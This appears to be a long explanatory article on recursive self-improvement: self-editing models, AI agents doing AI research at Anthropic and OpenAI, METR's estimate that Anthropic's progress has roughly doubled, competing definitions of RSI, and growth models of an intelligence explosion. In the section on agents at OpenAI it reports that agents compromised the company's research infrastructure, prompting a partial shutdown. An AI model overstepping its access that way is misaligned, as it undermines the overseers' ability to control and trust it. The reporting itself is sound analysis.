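W′ = W − α d dᵀ W.

An input that used to produce the output *y* now produces y − α d (d · y). With α at 0.5, an output that had 4 units in the direction *d* now has 2, and the part of the output at right angles to *d* stays the same. The edit weakens a pattern that is more common when the model is wrong, but it may not improve the answers, because the pattern might only be a sign that a problem is hard.

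Eight separate sessions each produce one candidate edit. Software tests the edits on 500 hidden problems and permanently adds the best one to the weights if it beats the current model. The edited model then writes the next round of edits, unlike in the main run of AIDE², where accepted versions did not become the next editor.

The gains were small. Accuracy on the hidden problems rose by 1.20 percentage points in the first generation, then by 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70, and there was no improvement in the fifth. The 0.10-point gain could easily be luck, because it amounts to 2 more correct answers out of 2,000 and comes from the best of eight candidates. On 500 separate problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000.

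Zhang and Li conclude that the edited model remains an effective editor. But they did not have the original model write the later edits too, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model became a better editor. The instructions also suggested comparing right and wrong answers, so the model did not have to invent that technique. The result is still modest evidence that an AI can reorganise its own learned network, which a reader of *Hard Takeoff* had doubted.

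### A new architecture with the old memories

None of these systems redesigned the neural network it ran on. The DGM can write any Python program, so in principle it could rewrite a training script and produce a new model. Zhang and colleagues left that for future work, partly because of the computing it would take. Even then, a model trained from scratch on a new design would be a successor to the old one.

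The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* uses "hard RSI" to mean a model changing its architecture while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. It gives the deliberately unrealistic example of a language model that replaces one of its main types of component with another kind of network without breaking itself. This is difficult because a model's knowledge is spread across weights that training has fitted to one architecture. In a different architecture, the same weights would generally produce nonsense.

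Adding a component is easier than replacing one. A reply to the post suggests adding new parameters that have no effect at first and letting training make them useful. If the old network computes f(x) and the new part computes g(x), the enlarged network can compute

f(x) + c · g(x).

When *c* is zero, the model gives exactly the same answers as before. The new part affects them only once training moves *c* away from zero, and that training can also change what the model remembers or which goals it pursues. The reply calls this something like "medium RSI".

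The original poster suspects that hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks and may need a kind of machine learning that nobody has invented yet. No experiment supports this opinion, and none of the systems above tests it. Success would also be hard to recognise. Developers could check a redesigned model's memory by asking it thousands of factual questions, but they have no comparable test of whether its goals are still the same.

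## AI systems that do AI research

No system that edits itself has redesigned the neural network it runs on, but AI systems already help people design and train the networks that will replace them. AI companies usually mean this kind of work, automated AI research, when they talk about recursive self-improvement (RSI). Only a successor benefits from what the agents find, so a full round of improvement takes as long as developing a new model.

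Companies mostly use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to describe where this work is heading. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes "progress toward RSI", while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), reserves the term for a system that can develop its own successor with no human help. Outside observers disagree about how much the work matters. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some experts saw the growing role of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. They disagree partly about which parts of research AI can do.

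### From a question to a result

Suppose a researcher wonders whether a model learns math faster if its training data starts with the easy problems. The first stage is choosing this question over many others. The second is designing an experiment, which includes deciding how large a test model to use, what to compare it with, and how many runs are enough to rule out luck. The third is writing the code that sorts the problems, and the fourth is running the experiment, which may take days and crash halfway. The last is judging the result, because a gain of 1 per cent may be noise or may vanish in a model a thousand times larger.

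| Stage | What AI does in late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Suggests ideas, but does little high-level planning | Set the priorities |
| Designing experiments | Can design a whole series once it has a problem and a way to score results | Decide which ideas deserve computing time |
| Writing code | Writes most of it | Direct and review the work |
| Running experiments | Starts and monitors runs, and finds the causes of crashes | Step in on longer tasks |
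| Judging results | Measures outcomes and checks code for faults | Decide which results to trust and whether to build on them |

OpenAI sorts its agents' work in a similar way, using a list of six phases from the research group Epoch AI, the last of which is communicating findings. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers used agents more for every kind of work. In January they mainly asked them for code, and by August they also relied on them much more for technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

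### Searching for a better score

AI research is easiest to automate when a program can score each attempt within minutes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, works on problems of this kind. A person supplies a program and an evaluator. Gemini models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions go into a database that supplies examples for later proposals. AlphaEvolve made one piece of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models therefore helped to shorten the training of their successors.

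The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a much smaller system, autoresearch, in March 2026. It runs on a single graphics chip. An agent can edit only one file, which contains the design and training procedure of a small language model. It makes a change, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. It can run about 100 experiments a night. Karpathy left the agent running for about two days on a model he had already tuned by hand. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, and these also worked on a larger model. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

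That is a real improvement of about 11 per cent, and it took Karpathy almost no effort. But the five-minute limit favours changes that help quickly, so the agent would have discarded an idea that only helps in long training runs.

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Favaro and Clark warn in a footnote that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. Company code that experts have tuned for years has far less room for improvement, which helps explain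 why AlphaEvolve gained only 23 per cent there. The comparison between the two Claude models is more informative because both started with the same code.

### Can AI choose the experiments?

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents made more of the decisions. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score has a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. The researchers measured how much of the distance between the two each method recovered:

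share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For example, if the floor were 60 per cent and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other, recovered 97 per cent.

The agents worked a total of 800 hours, compared with about 80 for two people working ordinary hours for a week, but their computing cost only about $18,000. Favaro and Clark add that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Still, the agents designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond making a given program faster.

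A second Anthropic study looked at single decisions. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run keeps crashing, took a wrong turn. It gave several models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. It chose the step from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, in 51 per cent of comparisons, and the step from Mythos Preview in 64 per cent.

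Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so a score above 50 per cent does not mean that the model has better judgment than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second would win 42 per cent overall. The test is more useful for tracking whether models are improving than for comparing them with people.

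Favaro and Clark write that people are, for now, better than models at research taste, which means deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Models may acquire taste in time, as they learned to explain why a joke is funny, but Favaro and Clark say it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce it.

If the choice of problems matters most, AI without taste will remain a capable assistant. Favaro and Clark reply that ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at that kind of work.

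### Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Tests show what AI can do, but a company may use it far less, or use it badly. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software after review, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

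The typical engineer also merged 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Elsewhere, the same article compares with 2021 to 2025, but output per engineer had hardly changed before 2025.) Favaro and Clark say the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines without measuring their quality. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

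Some of the examples are easier to interpret than the totals. After a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tried one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days. In April 2026, Claude also made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. But no engineer would have spent that long on those errors, so Anthropic gained a useful repair it would otherwise have gone without, rather than saving four years of work.

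OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not anyone uses the output, so four agents running in parallel for four hours count as two agent-workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

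The median researcher at OpenAI used over $600 worth of computation a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users over $7,000. Researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, although the company also had more computing power. An internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support became less active, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

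People also kept the power to stop the work. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted Astra, a model that might have critical hacking abilities, to more secure computers. The computing power used to train Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. Restricting one model can therefore leave the total amount of research nearly unchanged.

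### Why more code is not equally more research

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which AI can speed up 80. If AI makes those 80 hours of work ten times faster, they shrink to 8. The other 20 hours stay the same, so the project now takes 28 hours and runs about 3.6 times as fast, not ten times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With *p* for the share of the work that gets faster and *s* for how much faster it gets, the speedup of the whole is

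S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

For *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, this gives 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Doubling the AI's speed to *s* = 20 raises the result only to 4.2, and even infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 5. Extending AI to more of the work helps more. With *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 10, the project runs 5.3 times as fast.

AlphaEvolve, an AI system, has sped up the training of Gemini. It made one piece of the training code 23 per cent faster, but this cut training time by only 1 per cent, which implies that this code had accounted for about a twentieth of the total.

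The stages that AI does not speed up also take a growing share of everyone's time, rising in the example from 20 of 100 hours to 20 of 28. Anthropic has noticed this with code review, which became a bottleneck when engineers began to produce more code than their colleagues could read. Claude now reviews every change first, and Anthropic found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit as the other obstacles shrink, since an experiment that takes ten minutes to write may still need a week on thousands of chips.

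The formula assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work, but people change what they do when part of it takes much less time or effort. A researcher who used to spend a day deciding which of ten ideas to test may now test all ten. A dispute about Anthropic's figures is mainly about how far this avoids the bottleneck.

### How much more does a researcher get done?

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to work out what 8 times as much code implies about "researcher uplift", the factor by which a researcher's useful output has grown. Kwa starts from a standard formula in economics:

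Y = Cᵝ × N¹⁻ᵝ.

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code grows by a factor of M and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of Mᵝ. Kwa assumes researchers used to spend half their time coding, so β = 0.5. With M = 8, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, a researcher who spends half the time coding can never become more than twice as productive. Kwa argues that the eightfold increase in code counts against such a strict limit. If coding took no time, the researcher could do twice as much of everything else and would need twice as much code, so there would be no reason to write eight times as much. Either the additional code has some value of its own, or people at Anthropic write a lot of code that isn't worth having.

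The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa settles on about 2.5, counting only AI's help with code.

The weak point in Kwa's estimate is that more lines of code may not mean proportionally more useful work. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, near the middle of that range, its real code output has grown by a factor of 4.4, and Kwa's estimate drops to between 1.84 and 2.08. People also use AI to build things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on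 each other. A reader who replied to Kwa's post described testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

Kwa calls the conclusion a personal opinion and says others at METR disagree. The argument gives good reason to think coding is not a strict bottleneck, since it is hard to believe that most of the new code is useless. It is less convincing as a measurement, because a plausible guess about wordiness lowers the result to 2.

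In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would require AI to help as much as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The article describes this as very unlikely.

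Readers have good reason to distrust such estimates. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Those developers, unlike Anthropic's staff, had little experience with the tools, and the tools have since become much better. But the trial showed that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

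Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. In METR's May 2026 survey, people who use AI in technical work gave a median estimate of 3 times for the change in their speed, but 1.4 to 2 times for the change in the value of their work. Someone who finishes three times as many tasks creates less than three times the value if the additional tasks matter less.

Measured trials might settle the matter, but they have become harder to run because they need developers to do some tasks without AI, and many no longer want to. METR reported in February 2026 that developers held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, so its newer results probably understate the benefit, while the surveys probably overstate it. An uplift of around 2 or somewhat more at Anthropic in spring 2026 fits most of this evidence, but none of it rules out a lower figure.

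Even an exact value for researcher uplift would not reveal how much faster a company improves its models, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speedup of research = (researcher uplift)⁰·⁵⁵ × (growth in computing power)⁰·⁴⁵.

With computing power held constant, an uplift of 2.83 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 doubles its speed. The staff estimate of 4 would make it 2.1 times as fast. But Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" a lasting doubling of the company's overall progress, which is another reason to think the staff estimate was too high.

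### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Finding out whether models really improve faster requires measuring the models themselves, including unreleased ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data.

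*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked to use the unreleased models nor received them. METR did learn when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. That date matters because a model may help with research inside the company for months before the public hears of it, or without ever being released.

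METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3, and not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim. METR is unsure how far gains on tasks with clear answers carry over to other work.

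The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
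| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only uncertainty about each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing those assumptions produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value near 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

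METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the rise look steeper than it is. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The public models' scores alone could also fit a single jump at the release of Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace, but the newer internal scores make that less plausible.

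A faster pace doesn't have to come from AI. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. On a simple reading of the 80 per cent figure, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only 20 per cent without AI.

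The report mostly describes people working faster with AI. One researcher said the team used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tries far more of them. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If Anthropic's overall progress had sped up by anything close to that, its models would be improving far more than twice as fast. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

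The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra thinks the new figures mean that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its safety policy (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer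 from Anthropic, and that METR might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of what made research faster at one company would help its rivals. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR most on the most consequential question, whether the acceleration will continue. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked at the ones that matter, such as chip supply or the time people need to judge results.

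## How much feedback counts as recursive

People could agree with METR that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is the main reason, yet disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun. Some would say it began years ago, some that it has not begun, and some would first want to know whether the speedup will keep growing. They disagree because they require different amounts of feedback before calling it RSI.

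### Three tests for the same loop

In a 2026 METR note, the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sort the definitions now in use. In all of them, what models can do feeds back into how fast they improve.

| Test | Who uses it, according to METR | What it requires | Does AI meet it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feedback | Karpathy, Patel, Elon Musk, LessWrong | Models help to improve models | Yes |
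| Explosive growth | Nathan Lambert | Feedback strong enough for growth faster than exponential | Probably not, on very rough estimates |
| Full autonomy | Favaro and Clark | AI develops its own successor without human help | No |

The first test is easy to pass. AlphaEvolve passed it by cutting Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Willison (2026), a software developer, defines RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies the phrase to AI that is merely "contributing to speeding up" AI research. Anyone with access to a company's records can check whether a system qualifies in this sense, without having to predict the future. But this sense excludes very little. People have long used hammers to make hammers, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that almost any technology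 has contributed to its own improvement.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, the AI researcher Lambert sets out a stricter test. The loop must be closed, so that models keep improving themselves and producing further models. It must amplify itself, so that each new model brings bigger improvements than the last. And it must keep running without friction that flattens the growth curve. METR labels this growth faster than exponential, which is a simplification because Lambert describes friction that bends an *exponential* curve, and because a closed loop partly requires autonomy.

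Favaro and Clark define RSI by who does the work, and set no minimum speed. Clark also uses a looser definition. In *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) distinguishes "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI can autonomously design its own successor, from "prosaic" RSI, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies. Clark writes that the evidence from Anthropic, above all the eightfold rise in merged code, supports the idea that prosaic RSI has started there, though it is not conclusive. In an article published the same month and based on the same evidence, Favaro and Clark write of RSI that "we are not there yet". Both statements can be true because they use different definitions, but a reader who sees only one will get a very different impression from a reader who sees only the other.

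The eightfold rise is also weaker evidence for the prosaic version than it looks. It may show that engineers work faster, but the speedup compounds only if their faster work produces models that speed up the work again.

Whitfill and Cunningham decided to stop using RSI as a technical term. In a paper with seven other economists, they ask instead about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI makes AI progress speed up even if the number of researchers, the computing power for training and all other outside inputs stay the same. A company that doubles its pace while tripling its staff and chips has not shown that its acceleration is self-sustaining.

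Related terms also vary in meaning. Tom Davidson's 2021 definition of "explosive growth", as collected by Cunningham, was world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. In a 2026 paper by Davidson and three other economists, the term means faster-than-exponential growth. World output growing by a steady 35 per cent a year would meet only the 2021 definition.

### How well AI manages without people

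An AI system could do research with full autonomy and do it very badly, so a yes-or-no test of autonomy is not enough. In an April 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra instead defines three milestones by what would happen to progress if either the people or the AI systems disappeared.

*Adequacy* is the first point at which AI can make any progress without people. No major sector of the economy has reached it. Farms depend heavily on machines, but without people to do farm work, the tractors would stand still and people would starve. *Parity* comes when losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people. *Supremacy* comes when progress would speed up without the people, as in chess, where a human partner can no longer help a computer win.

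Suppose a company's models currently improve by 100 points a year. If the agents alone could manage 3 points and the researchers alone 40, the company has reached adequacy but is far from parity. If the agents alone could manage 45 and the researchers alone 40, it has passed parity, though its models would still improve less than half as fast without the researchers. The two figures need not add up to 100, because researchers and agents make each other more productive.

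Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 per cent. In the example, the agents alone would have to manage more than 75 points. Cotra calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary" and says that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple how long they expect to wait.

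In April 2026 Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. Huge teams of agents working without people would probably get stuck within weeks. Cotra expected adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. AI may reach adequacy without anyone noticing, since no company would hand its research to agents that can barely do the work.

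### One equation, three kinds of growth

The growth test has an exact form:

dy/dt = y^(1−β).

Here *y* is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of a company's AI, *t* is time, and dy/dt is how fast *y* is rising at a given moment. β (beta) determines how the current level affects the speed of further progress. Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate, y^(−β). As *y* rises, the growth rate falls if β is positive, stays constant if β is zero (which is exponential growth), and rises if β is negative.

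Starting from *y* = 1, the solution is y = (1 + βt)^(1/β), or eᵗ when β is zero, where e is about 2.72.

| Time | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | unbounded |

All three columns start with the same growth rate, and in all three, earlier progress makes later progress faster. With β = 0.5, *y* gains 1.25 in the first unit of time and 1.75 in the second. The gains get bigger, as Lambert's second condition requires if read literally, but the growth rate halves.

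With β = −0.5, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last. The first takes 0.59 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Infinitely many doublings fit into two units, so *y* passes every finite level before *t* = 2. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this case, although self-sustaining acceleration needs only a rising growth rate.

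In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to reach infinity. The equation would stop fitting at some point, much as an exponential curve stops fitting the growth of bacteria once they fill their dish. It could still describe a long and important part of the rise.

### What makes β positive or negative

Recent work on this builds on a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. With slightly different letters from those Jones used, the model is

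dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−b).

*A* is the level of knowledge, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is their basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.41 times as fast. *b* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, β equals *b*, so any positive *b* makes growth slow down.

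Now suppose AI systems as good as the researchers do all the work on a fixed stock of chips, and let *A* stand for how efficiently they use those chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So L = C × A, where *C* is computing power, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−b).

This means β = *b* − λ. With λ = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8, β is 0.3, and progress slows down even though no person is involved. With *b* = 0.3, β is −0.2, and progress speeds up. Full automation therefore lowers β but doesn't guarantee that it becomes negative. Ord adds that such a model includes growth in the number of AI researchers but not the possibility that they also become more intelligent, so it may understate what could happen.

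Ideas seem to get harder to find. According to Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. They also cite studies of software and AI algorithms which find that past progress doesn't speed up later progress enough to sustain acceleration on its own. Any self-sustaining acceleration would have to come from the additional feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research.

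Limits on computing power can weaken that loop, because a company that doubles its AI researchers but not its chips may have twice as many ideas but test no more of them than before. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with seven other economists, describes that study's findings as inconclusive.

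Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs before they pay off. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where *T* is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. If *T* is 100 and better algorithms raise *A* from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 then adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Real algorithms are not this dependent on scale, but other researchers have found that a good deal of past progress in algorithms was larger at the scale of leading models than at small scale.

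Help from other sectors lowers β. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in a paper in Cunningham's collection, model research as a network in which advances in one field speed up others. For instance, AI might help design better chips, which would then speed up AI research. There is also an economic loop, in which better models earn more money, which buys more chips and data. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop could. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the loops must add up to more than 1, so loops of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would be enough. They think the economic loop is obviously already at work inside individual AI companies, though they expect its larger effects to be slower.

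### The length of a cycle

In the equation, every tiny improvement helps immediately. In practice, a company has to finish a better model before that model can do any research. Ord calls the time it takes to go round the loop once the *generation time* and shows that it matters at least as much as the gain per round.

If improvements in the β = −0.5 case take effect only every half unit of time, the level rises from 1 to 1.5, 2.42, 4.30 and 8.76. The last figure is the level at *t* = 2, by which time the level in the continuous equation grows without bound. Growth is still faster than exponential, because the percentage increase rises each round, from 50 to 61, 78 and 104 per cent.

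The same holds for any loop whose rounds have a minimum length. Only a limited number of rounds can finish before a given date, and each adds a limited amount, so there is no singularity however strong the feedback is. A singularity requires each round to be enough shorter than the last that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, they then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so computer speed would reach infinity after four years.

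Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of any real cycle could shrink towards zero. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but developing a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably soon run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same.

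In a scenario Ord finds plausible, growth would be faster than exponential while automation shortens the cycle from human to machine speed. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth would return to exponential, but much steeper than before, and eventually level off. By Lambert's test, RSI would have started and later stopped, even though AI would by then be doing all the research and making progress faster than ever.

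### What the measurements say so far

Cunningham and colleagues try to roughly estimate how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three numbers, and the product must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

- *The return to research* is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient for each additional 1 per cent of research effort. They put it at about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year.
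- *The response of capability to efficiency* is about 6.5. In other words, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- *The response of research effort to capability* is the share by which one more point on the index increases effective research effort. Almost no evidence exists for this number.

The unknown number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. If a model that scores one point higher makes research 15 per cent more productive, algorithms eventually become about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds about another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

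*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "recursive reproduction number", which plays much the same role as *k* in Fermi's reactor. The paper's threshold is the point where the gains from better AI outweigh the growing difficulty of research, and crossing it does not require any particular level of intelligence.

To estimate the missing number, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity then. If it now makes them 4 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added about 9 per cent to their productivity. One point would then lead to a little under 0.6 of another, and that to about 0.3, so the effect would shrink towards zero.

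The result is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the calculation | Gain per point | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% |
| AI makes staff 2 times as productive, not 4 | 4% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points | 17% | 15% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% |

The staff estimate is probably too high and covers only people's share of the work. It also concerned Mythos Preview, while Cunningham and colleagues use a different model's score. On the other hand, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and they think the gain per point is rising. They take their figure for algorithmic progress from a 2024 study, and they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year.

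Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders cannot correct for this because they don't know how much AI companies spend on running AI for research compared with staff and experiments.

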